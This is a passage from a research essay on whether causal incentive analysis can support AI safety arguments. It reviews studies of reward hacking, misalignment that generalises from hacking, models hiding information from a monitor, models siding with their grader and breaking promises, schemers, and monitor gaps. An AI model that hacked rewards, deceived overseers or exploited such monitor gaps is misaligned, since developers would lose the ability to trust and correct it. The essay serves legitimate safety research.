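Training a model on its own outputs can spread a habit beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a verbal tic to a reward for playful language that applied only when the model used a "Nerdy" personality. Some rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as examples for further training, which reinforced the tic. The tic was harmless, but a diagram of the Nerdy training alone would omit this reuse of outputs, through which the tic could reach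 other personalities.

### How much do designers know?

Everitt and colleagues' defence is that many arrows follow from design choices. This is most convincing for links within a program. In MONA, for example, anyone can check in the code that later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions, without needing a theory of human psychology.

But an implementation can differ from its design. Developers may keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, out of the reward calculation because rewarding it could teach the model to hide its real reasons. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for its Mythos model. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed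 for a long time. An earlier error had affected fewer episodes in the training of Opus 4.6. A diagram based on the intended design would have been wrong for all three models. The reported exposure doesn't show how much their reasoning changed.

Cursor's problem with broken tool calls had a different cause. The engineers chose to discard those examples without foreseeing what this would reward. With GPT-4o, the link from user approval to the released model ran partly through a management decision that nobody could have found by reading the training code.

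A safety argument therefore needs evidence about the training process as it actually ran. To check for a link from chain of thought to reward, engineers could change the reasoning, keep the final answer fixed, and see whether the reward changes. They could also record where each batch of training data came from and which tests they used to choose the checkpoint. Krueger and colleagues propose using their small tests to compare learning algorithms. A developer could run a whole training procedure on the dilemma, including its selection steps, to see whether it produces cooperation. A pass would give no evidence about links that the test leaves out, such as those through real users.

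When designers are unsure about a link, it is safer to draw the arrow. For the control criterion, an unnecessary arrow can create a path but never remove one, so it can only cause a false alarm. But if the designers draw every link they suspect, the criterion may no longer rule out the incentives they are worried about. They would then have to show that particular links are absent, or measure how strong those links are.

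## Do trained models pursue what their training rewards?

A diagram of an objective describes optimal policies, but training may not produce one. The model may never have tried the best strategy, or it may keep behaviors from earlier training. Even a model that behaves optimally could have any of several motives, because its reward depends only on its behavior.

### What training reinforces

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning will not necessarily come to pursue reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens its routines for recognising and grabbing rubbish, even if the robot has no concept of reward.

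Researchers were also collecting cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits the training data but differs from the intended one. The standard example is the agent that ran to where the coin usually was. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

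The replicator equation, from population biology, gives a simple picture of how rewards and starting tendencies combine. If a model uses strategy i with probability p_i, then

dp_i/dt = k · p_i · (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the strategy's average reward, r̄ is the average over all strategies, and k is the speed of learning. A strategy that earns more than average becomes more common, but the less the model already uses it, the more slowly it spreads. Suppose that two strategies compete and the better one has a constant advantage, with k times that advantage equal to 1. If the better strategy starts at 1% of attempts, it reaches 50% after 4.6 units of training. If it starts at one in a million, it needs 13.8. And if the two strategies earn the same reward, the ratio between them never changes, so the model's starting tendencies decide which one dominates.

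*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies an equation of this kind to a language model. The model's behaviour after supervised training, in which it learns to imitate example answers, helped predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, although some behaviours became much more or less common. Accounting for how much the reward favoured each behaviour improved the predictions. A version of the equation for the reward itself, fitted to a single run, predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

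In the equation, a rare strategy always has some chance to grow. But a real training run makes a limited number of attempts at each problem, and it can't reward a strategy that never appears in them. If a model uses a strategy once in 1,000 attempts on average, the strategy has only a 6% chance of appearing in 64 attempts.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this with models that bet on either a key, which usually works, or a hammer, which works better when a rule has changed. In the main experiment, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the starting models and the optimal policy. When the models rarely tried the hammer, training kept rewarding the key, and the already small probability of choosing the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half.

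It can therefore be reasonable to assume near-optimal behaviour for strategies that a model already explores, but badly wrong for others. Falling short of the optimum sometimes helps safety, as when the MONA team's bidding agents failed to settle on collusion, but it's unreliable because another model might try the profitable strategy more often. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model explores first can determine the solution it learns.

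### A reversed reward that changed almost nothing

The MONA team discovered by accident how strongly a model's starting tendencies can shape what it learns. In their loan task, a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned an applicant's nationality, and the ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through hints. The penalty alone may not explain this behaviour, because the model also learned to hint in a run where the team had mistakenly swapped the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it earned more for mentioning nationality.

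An optimal model would have stated the nationality openly, which would have earned the bonus and made the later decision easy. The trained model only hinted at it, and its results were almost the same as those of models trained with the penalty.

The team suspects that ordinary safety training had already made the model reluctant to show bias in loan decisions. The model rarely mentioned nationality outright, so the monitor's reward had almost no behavior to act on, whether it was positive or negative. The model did sometimes produce useful hints, and the reward for correct decisions reinforced those. This explanation is a guess based on a single mistaken run. Still, the run shows that a model can learn to hide information without being rewarded for hiding it.

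The team points out that monitoring a model's written reasoning might not reveal deception if developers train the model not to reason openly about deception and a later stage of training rewards it. The model might then learn to deceive without ever writing down that it is doing so.

Incentive analysis identified the link that MONA removed to stop the hack, but an analyst who assumed optimal behaviour would have predicted the wrong result for the reversed reward.

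### Traits that spread without earning reward

Training can also strengthen a trait that has no effect on the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses such cases with the Price equation, another tool from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

ΔT = Cov(w, T)

Here T is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that attempt's probability. The covariance is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to gain probability.

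Suppose a coding model writes long comments in 60% of its correct programs and 40% of its incorrect ones, and the grader ignores comments. If half the programs are correct at first, half of all programs have long comments. If training raises the share of correct programs to 90% without changing the 60% and 40% rates, the share of programs with long comments rises to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%.

The researchers first built an artificial task in which a trait was correlated with the quality of an action but wasn't part of the reward function. They varied the strength of the correlation and how common the trait was at the start, and the equation tracked the changes closely. They then tested it on small language models. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts could not spread, no matter how strongly it would have correlated with reward.

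This limits what designers can conclude from a missing path. In the coding example, no path runs from comments to reward, so the graphical criterion correctly rules out a control incentive on comments, but training still makes them more common. Training could also make a harmful trait more common if that trait tends to accompany good work.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, presents a framework intended to measure such pressures. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

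An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward deliberately, by working out what will earn it. Training can reinforce this reasoning in every environment, but it reinforces a local habit only in the one environment where that habit works. If developers divide the same number of training steps among 100 environments instead of one, each local habit gets a hundredth of the practice. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very unlikely at first. One commenter on *Physics of RL* added that this requires reward-seeking to transfer between environments more easily than the model can learn the local skills. Another pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, so a strategy can spread widely without being reward-seeking.

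### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

Learning to cheat on one task may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The reward for passing a coding test doesn't depend on how the model behaves in the other tests, so a diagram of the coding task gives no reason to expect the misbehavior there.

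How developers describe a training task can affect what generalises from it. In inoculation prompting, they change the training instructions to permit the hack. The hack earns the same reward as before, but the model no longer has to disobey anyone to get it. According to Højmark and colleagues, who cite MacDiarmid's team among others, this partly reduces the wider misalignment, although the training can still generalise in undesirable ways. Two training runs with the same loophole and the same reward can therefore produce models with different tendencies.

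In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom, working at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the finding with open models. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. One let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In others, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes, such as fake blog posts and research papers.

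The table gives results for some of the models that learned to hack. The overall score combines several tests of misalignment, one of which checks whether the model will frame a colleague.

| How the model knew about the hacks | Model | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
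| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

With the documents, most of the increase in misalignment came from the test about framing a colleague. Some of the increase may have been unrelated to hacking, since the small Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when the researchers ran the same training with the loopholes closed. In two of the four models, the documents alone raised misalignment scores before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid's team had not seen. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

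Exploration mattered here as well. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from the documents alone, and the Olmo models did so only after the researchers changed the training settings to encourage exploration. The reproduction therefore supports a weaker version of the original claim, that reward hacking can lead to serious misalignment elsewhere but doesn't do so consistently.

Golechha and colleagues also varied a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, a model could learn to hack while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, the model reasoned about the hack more openly and was more misaligned in other tests. A model's stated reasons may therefore not reliably show what its training has reinforced.

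### Do models side with their grader?

A model can exploit its reward without reasoning about reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on the answer. The boat that circled for power-ups was hacking its reward but had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward while behaving exactly as its designers wish, for example if it decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice.

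The two motives often lead to the same behaviour. To distinguish them, Højmark, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed a model's beliefs about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed to match. They instilled the beliefs by training the model on synthetic documents, because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

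One belief would not be enough. If a model reads that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, it might use more of them because it assumes that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers a feature f while another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the measure is

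grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f

The team applied this to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

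In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
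|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than the individual rates because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports to regulators, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its reward increased its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each model favoured the party it had learned to please.

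These experiments resemble Kenton and colleagues' retraining test for agents, but Højmark and colleagues change only what the model believes about its grader and don't reward it for acting on that belief. If the model's behaviour changes, earlier training must already have given it a tendency to act on such beliefs. The method doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

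The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a course project that tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, using checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking can also vary within one model, which might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat but think about graders in tasks that look like its training environments.

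### A causal graph of selection

Several motives can earn the same reward, so some researchers have tried to diagram what makes a motive survive training. The graph in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts with the computations inside a model that influence its actions. It traces the consequences of those actions through training to a final node, which represents the influence those computations will have once the model is in use.

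One example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its programs pass plus a score from a reward model. To predict whether a motive will survive, the analyst asks which actions it would lead to and how much those actions would increase the motive's later influence. Suppose the model wants a high reward figure in its log files. If it passes more tests to raise that figure, the real reward rises too, and training strengthens the motive. Editing the log would leave the real reward unchanged, so training would not strengthen the motive.

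A causal influence diagram takes the agent's utility as given. In the selection graph, the reward is only a step on the way to influence, and the model's own goal can be almost any node. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that selection could favour equally:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, continued influence, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- A schemer wants something that influence would help it achieve later, such as long-term power, and so behaves well enough to be selected.
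- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together earn the maximum reward.

If the reward is flawed, the motive the designers intended earns less reward than these motives. Training might still produce it, because training stops before behaviour is optimal and the starting model may strongly favour it. Mallen and Shlegeris group such influences under "implicit priors". Simple motives may be easier for a network to represent, while narrow habits may be faster to use than reasoning about long-term goals. These considerations favour different motives, and nobody has measured how much each one matters.

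The graph can also include the developers' own tests. For example, developers might offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that pursues only reward would accept and be detected, while a schemer that aims to remain in use would refuse. The test could therefore favour schemers over reward-seekers if developers had no other way to detect schemers.

Mallen and Shlegeris offer no theorem comparable to the graphical criteria, and their graph leaves out the order of events. If early penalties stop a model from trying a hack, it may never try a version that would be rewarded, even though the graph shows that selection would favour it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 follow-up, adds that the selection model omits reflection, which might be the main source of AI motivations. It also predicts that motives will change after training as AI systems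 acquire better memory and communicate with one another.

### If models seek reward, and if they don't

If stronger and more varied training does turn models into reward-seekers, incentive analysis should predict their behaviour better. Such models would look for whatever raises their reward and act on it, even in environments where training had not taught them a specific habit. But the analyst would need a diagram of what the model believes. The late o3 checkpoint acted on false documents about its grader, so a correct diagram of the grading would have led to the wrong prediction.

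The analyst would also have to know what kind of reward the model seeks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes the classic motive, wanting high reward on the current episode, from similar ones, such as wanting training to reinforce the present action. Under MONA, later rewards don't reinforce the present action, so a model that wanted only this reinforcement would have no reason to set up a later hack. A model that wanted the highest total reward for the episode might still have a reason to do so.

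Other evidence suggests that motives can come from elsewhere, including pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and training aimed at its character. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning that targeted beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training hadn't covered, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. A good motive may therefore persist where no reward supports it, and so could a bad one.

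If so, removing an incentive stops training from strengthening a motive but may leave an existing motive in place. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that rewarding a model's process instead of its outcomes, as MONA does, doesn't change how strongly training selects for schemers, because a schemer would take whatever steps the overseer approves of and get as much reward as a model with good motives. MONA training did remove a hack that a network already performed in Camera Dropbox, but that network, unlike a schemer, blocked the camera openly, so its behaviour scored worse under the new objective.

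## Can the causal model be recovered from a trained model?

So far, people have drawn every causal diagram by hand, and one missing arrow can hide an incentive. A capable system may have had to learn many of the same causal relationships to do its job. If so, researchers might be able to extract the diagram from the system instead of assuming it. Since 2024, Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proved several results about when a system's behaviour reveals a model of its surroundings and when it doesn't.

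### Adapting to changed environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers a system that makes one decision in an environment it may only partly see. Someone changes the environment and tells the system what has changed, and the system has to choose well without retraining. Each change applies a fixed rule to a variable's value, such as setting it to a constant or switching yes to no. Changes can also be mixed at random, so that one happens with probability q and another otherwise.

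The system's regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of its own policy. If the regret is zero after every such change and mixture, the system's choices determine all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that affect the utility. If the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missed. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the state of the environment.

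The proof works by finding the point at which the system's decision changes. Suppose a system earns a point for correctly guessing whether the grass is wet, which it can't see. Researchers want to know the probability p that the grass is wet when the sprinkler is on. They tell the system that they will turn on the sprinkler with probability q, and otherwise dry the grass by hand. The grass is then wet with probability q·p, so an optimal system guesses "wet" whenever q·p is above 0.5. If its guess changes at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

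The researchers then repeat the experiment with the sprinkler off, but wet the grass by hand in the remaining cases. If p is now 0.3, the guess changes at q = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The two values of p differ, so the sprinkler affects the grass. The general proof starts from the direct causes of the utility and works backwards to their causes. The researchers need the utility function and a list of variables that includes all common causes, but they don't need to know the arrows.

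Richens and Everitt present this as a reply to critics who think causal safety methods are impractical because the causal models are hard to learn. A sufficiently adaptable system must already have learned a causal model, and the proof provides a way to extract it. But few real systems are likely to meet the proof's conditions. A recommender, for instance, would have to keep making good recommendations after any change to how its users form opinions.

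Losing weak links is also a problem for incentive analysis. If posts change opinions only slightly, the recovered diagram might omit the arrow from posts to opinions, and the graphical criterion would then rule out a control incentive that exists.

The theorem also excludes tasks in which the decision affects the utility by changing the environment. These include most reinforcement learning and any recommender that changes its users' opinions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to such tasks. The paper's example is a factory robot that moves around, handles tools and transforms products.

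### Pursuing many goals

A system can also reveal what it knows by pursuing many different goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that sees the full state of its environment and receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

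√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.03 for goals of 500. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With P = 0.01 and 50 steps, the error can be as large as 0.02, which is twice P, so the agent may not have learned that the event is possible.

The researchers infer these probabilities from which of two incompatible goals the agent chooses to pursue. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. Before the lever is pulled 100 times, the agent must commit to either having the door open on at most k pulls or having it open on more than k. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 70, the lever works about 70% of the time.

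Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. The researchers prove that such an agent's optimal policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities. This matters for MONA, which rewards each step separately. A language model trained that way may well have learned about long-term consequences from text, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could recover this knowledge from its behaviour.

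Even a perfect set of these probabilities can leave the direction of an arrow undetermined. In the example of the stop signal and the warning light, an agent can plan well without knowing which controls the other. It would need that knowledge only if someone altered one of them by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Incentive analysis depends on the direction of arrows, so the 2024 theorem is more useful for it, although the theorem's conditions are harder to meet.

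### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Researchers usually see a system only in its training environment and want to know what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the system has a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training, and that it chooses the best decision according to this model. They then determine which of its future choices an observer could rule out.

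In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Some patients will soon start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. The table shows the chance of a good outcome under each of two causal models the AI might have learned.

| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
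| Training, both models | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| Second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The two models agree on every combination of blood pressure and outcome in training, so no amount of training data can show which one the AI has learned. The data narrow the possibilities only a little. In the AI's model, the advantage of treatment 1 for patients on the second drug could still be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. An observer could rule out a choice only if this whole range were on one side of zero.

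The range narrows if the AI has also learned from environments in which someone fixed some of the variables. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, they can't rule out any choice.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a slightly different goal from the intended one. Suppose the AI's own measure agrees with the medical test at least 90% of the time when the test shows a good outcome. The possible disadvantage of treatment 1 then grows from 40 to 64 points. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures are related, they can't infer anything about what the AI will do from its training behaviour.

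These limits are compatible with the world-model theorems, which apply only when researchers can observe how the system behaves in many changed environments or with many goals. A developer who wants to extract a causal model therefore has to test the system under many such conditions, and ordinary training logs won't be enough.

### What a recovered model would leave open

Carey cautions that an agent may have causal knowledge that its overseers can't read. The theorems prove that the information is present in the agent's policy, but extracting it can take a great many carefully chosen tests. Richens and colleagues leave methods that scale to larger environments for future work. They also note that their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the recovered model to plan.

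Carey also cautions that knowing the effect of every intervention doesn't settle counterfactual questions, as the two models of watered lawns showed. In the medical example, treatment 1 does better on average in training, but it could still harm anywhere from none to 40% of patients compared with treatment 0.

Questions about fairness are even harder to answer. An observer might want to know whether, in the AI's model, a patient's outcome would have been different if the patient had been of a different race. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's behaviour in training can never show that the outcome would have differed, or that any difference would have been small.

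A recovered model with the right arrows would still be enough to rule out control incentives, but generally not to measure their size or calculate path-specific objectives.

A system's picture of the world also differs from its designers' picture of how they trained it. The designers' picture includes which rewards reinforce which actions, where the reward model's data came from and how the company chose a checkpoint. A medical AI could treat patients well without knowing any of this, so a perfect copy of its knowledge about blood pressure wouldn't reveal a mistake in its training code.

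Even if the system has beliefs about its training, they may be false, as the o3 checkpoints' beliefs about their grader were. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, the method of Richens and colleagues recovers those beliefs instead of the true environment. That would be the right model for predicting what the agent will do, but working out what training reinforced would require a model of the true environment, so a safety argument may need both.

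### Measuring intentions and effort

Other researchers have tried to infer what a system is aiming for. Kenton and colleagues do this in discovery experiments by changing how a system's actions affect the world. *The Reasons that Agents Act* refines Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have reason to act as it did were that outcome already guaranteed. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

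The paper extends the definition to agents with several reasons for acting. It also gives a version that depends only on behaviour, and uses it to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models. The two versions agree if the agent behaves optimally after every relevant change. If a language model often behaves suboptimally, a failure to adapt could mean either that it didn't intend the outcome or that it didn't see another way to achieve it.

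MacDermott and colleagues' maximum-entropy measure scores how goal-directed a system is by how much better an observer could predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can see which of two squares holds the cheese. If it always goes to the cheese, it scores 1 bit. If it does so 90% of the time, it scores about 0.53 bits, and if it moves at random, it scores zero. The score is also zero for any goal the system can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on policies in small simulated environments and hope to apply it to the inside of neural networks.

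A mouse with poor eyesight would also score low, however much it wanted the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

For example, suppose random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, and the model would build an 18 cm tower if it fully used its abilities. If it builds a 17.4 cm tower, its goal-directedness is (17.4 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.8.

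The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic simulated tasks with three to five blocks:

- In the information task, the model takes noisy measurements of the blocks and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them.
- In the thinking task, it learns the heights and divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- In the planning task, it also has to build the towers, despite random errors and distracting passages from Wikipedia.
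- The combined task is the same as the planning task, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

To estimate what each model could do, the researchers tested the necessary skills separately and used the results to simulate its best performance on the whole task. They ran each model 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

No model appeared fully goal-directed on the information task or the combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't bring it up to its estimated potential. The models ranked in roughly the same order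 on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a fairly general property of the models.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the models may have been balancing the task against other goals from training, such as keeping answers short. Low goal-directedness towards the prompt's goal is therefore not evidence that a model lacks strong goals of its own. The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the scores don't apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

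The results also matter for the world-model theorems, because a model that doesn't use all its abilities will have higher regret, and its choices won't reveal everything it has learned. Examining its internals may reveal more. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probing, an attempt to read information from a network's internal activity. In the behavioural tests, irrelevant goal-like cues affected the agent, but task changes that preserved difficulty did not.

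### Asking a language model to draw the diagram

A more direct approach is to ask a language model to write down the causal structure of its task. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a model draw a causal influence diagram before it acts. The model receives the user's instructions and a list of available actions, then adds nodes for its decisions, its objectives and outside factors. A program converts the diagram to text and adds it to the model's prompt, with an instruction to use the diagram to predict the consequences of each action. The model can revise the diagram as it learns more.

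One of their tests, RedCode-Exec, has 4,050 cases in which an agent is given harmful code to run or asked to write some. The researchers compared their method with a basic prompt and a prompt that told the model to put safety first.

| Model | Refused: basic prompt | Refused: safety prompt | Refused: diagram | Attack succeeded: safety prompt | Attack succeeded: diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
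| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% | 60% | 52% |

The method also did well on MobileSafetyBench, which tests agents that operate a phone. GPT-4o's refusal rate on risky tasks was 54 percentage points higher than with a prompt that asked it to list possible dangers first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 86% of these tasks. But both models completed up to 14% fewer of the harmless tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. On AgentHarm, where many requests are openly harmful, the improvement over existing safety prompts was smaller.

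These results show that drawing a diagram can make a model more cautious, but they don't show that the diagram is correct. The program that checks each diagram can detect structural errors, such as loops and disconnected parts, but not whether an arrow represents a real cause. A model might refuse to run harmful code because its diagram includes a node called "data leak", even if the arrows around that node are wrong. Researchers could test this by reversing or shuffling some of the arrows and seeing whether the refusal rate falls. They could also ask the model to predict the effects of changes to the environment, make those changes, and compare the results with its predictions.

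Even an accurate diagram of this kind would describe the task and the objectives the model wrote down for itself. It wouldn't show what training rewarded, or whether the model would pursue those objectives when they conflicted with others it had learned.

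## What would a safety argument from incentives look like, and does other theory come closer?

A theorem about a missing incentive can support one step of a safety case, but the other steps need different evidence. Suppose a company trains a coding agent with MONA and uses it internally to write and test software. The company wants to show that the agent won't cause unacceptable harm by setting up later rewards, for instance by writing weak tests and then exploiting them. It could argue as follows:

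1. The training code matches the causal diagram for MONA.
2. No later reward reaches the update for an earlier step.
3. The agent therefore has no control incentive on later states or rewards.
4. The agent has not acquired a motive to set up later rewards from any other source.
5. Overseers catch harmful single steps, including attempts to mislead them.
6. Any harmful effects that remain are tolerable where the company uses the agent.

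| Premise | Type of support | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Code matches diagram | Inspection | The theorem describes a different training process |
| Later rewards don't reach earlier updates | Inspection and experiment | Training can reinforce the first steps of a hack |
| No control incentive on later states or rewards | Theorem, given the premises above | Nothing rules out that training rewards setting up hacks |
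| No such motive from elsewhere | Open | The agent may set up hacks that its training never rewarded |
| Harmful single steps are caught | Experiment, with large gaps | Training reinforces the harmful step directly |
| Remaining effects are tolerable | Open, and specific to each use | The agent does harm without any incentive to |

### Checking the update

The company can check much of the training process directly. In a simple policy-gradient method, ordinary training changes the network's parameters after each episode in proportion to

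Σ_i [r_i + γ·r_{i+1} + … + γ^(T−i)·r_T] · ∇log π(a_i|s_i)

where ∇log π(a_i|s_i) is again the change that makes action a_i more likely. MONA replaces the rewards in square brackets with the immediate reward and approval for step i alone. Raising the final reward by 1 therefore strengthens the first action by γ^(T−1) in ordinary training and by nothing in MONA. To test this, engineers can repeat an update with a different final reward, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the contribution from the first step changes.

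Such a test can reveal links that look harmless in the code. Many training programs subtract a batch's average reward from each reward in it. If a batch of N rewards mixes early and late steps, raising one final reward by 1 lowers the adjusted reward for every other step by 1/N. This slightly discourages the early steps that led to the high reward, so the update no longer matches the diagram. Averaging separately over first steps, second steps and so on removes the link.

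A test of one update can't detect slower routes, such as checkpoint selection, so the company would also need records of the whole training process.

### Motives, overseers and remaining harm

The premise about other motives is much harder to support. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed five possible sources of misalignment. Training can reward a bad behaviour directly, or reward one bad behaviour that generalises to others. A model can keep a bad behaviour from pretraining, which Anthropic believes is why Claude agents have resorted to blackmail. It can also generalise badly from examples that are individually harmless, or reason deceptively while producing innocent-looking data.

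MONA's theorem addresses only direct reward, and only for multi-step behaviour. MONA could contribute to one of the other sources, because its overseers approve of actions for their long-term value and so reward steps in long-range plans. Anthropic suggests that rewarding long-range planning might, in theory, teach a model to seek power even if every rewarded outcome was benign.

Anthropic's tests of its training monitor give some idea of how well overseers might catch single-step hacks. The monitor flagged about 90% of the reward hacks the company tried often enough to count as a severe problem. It missed hacks such as doing only the graded part of a task and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

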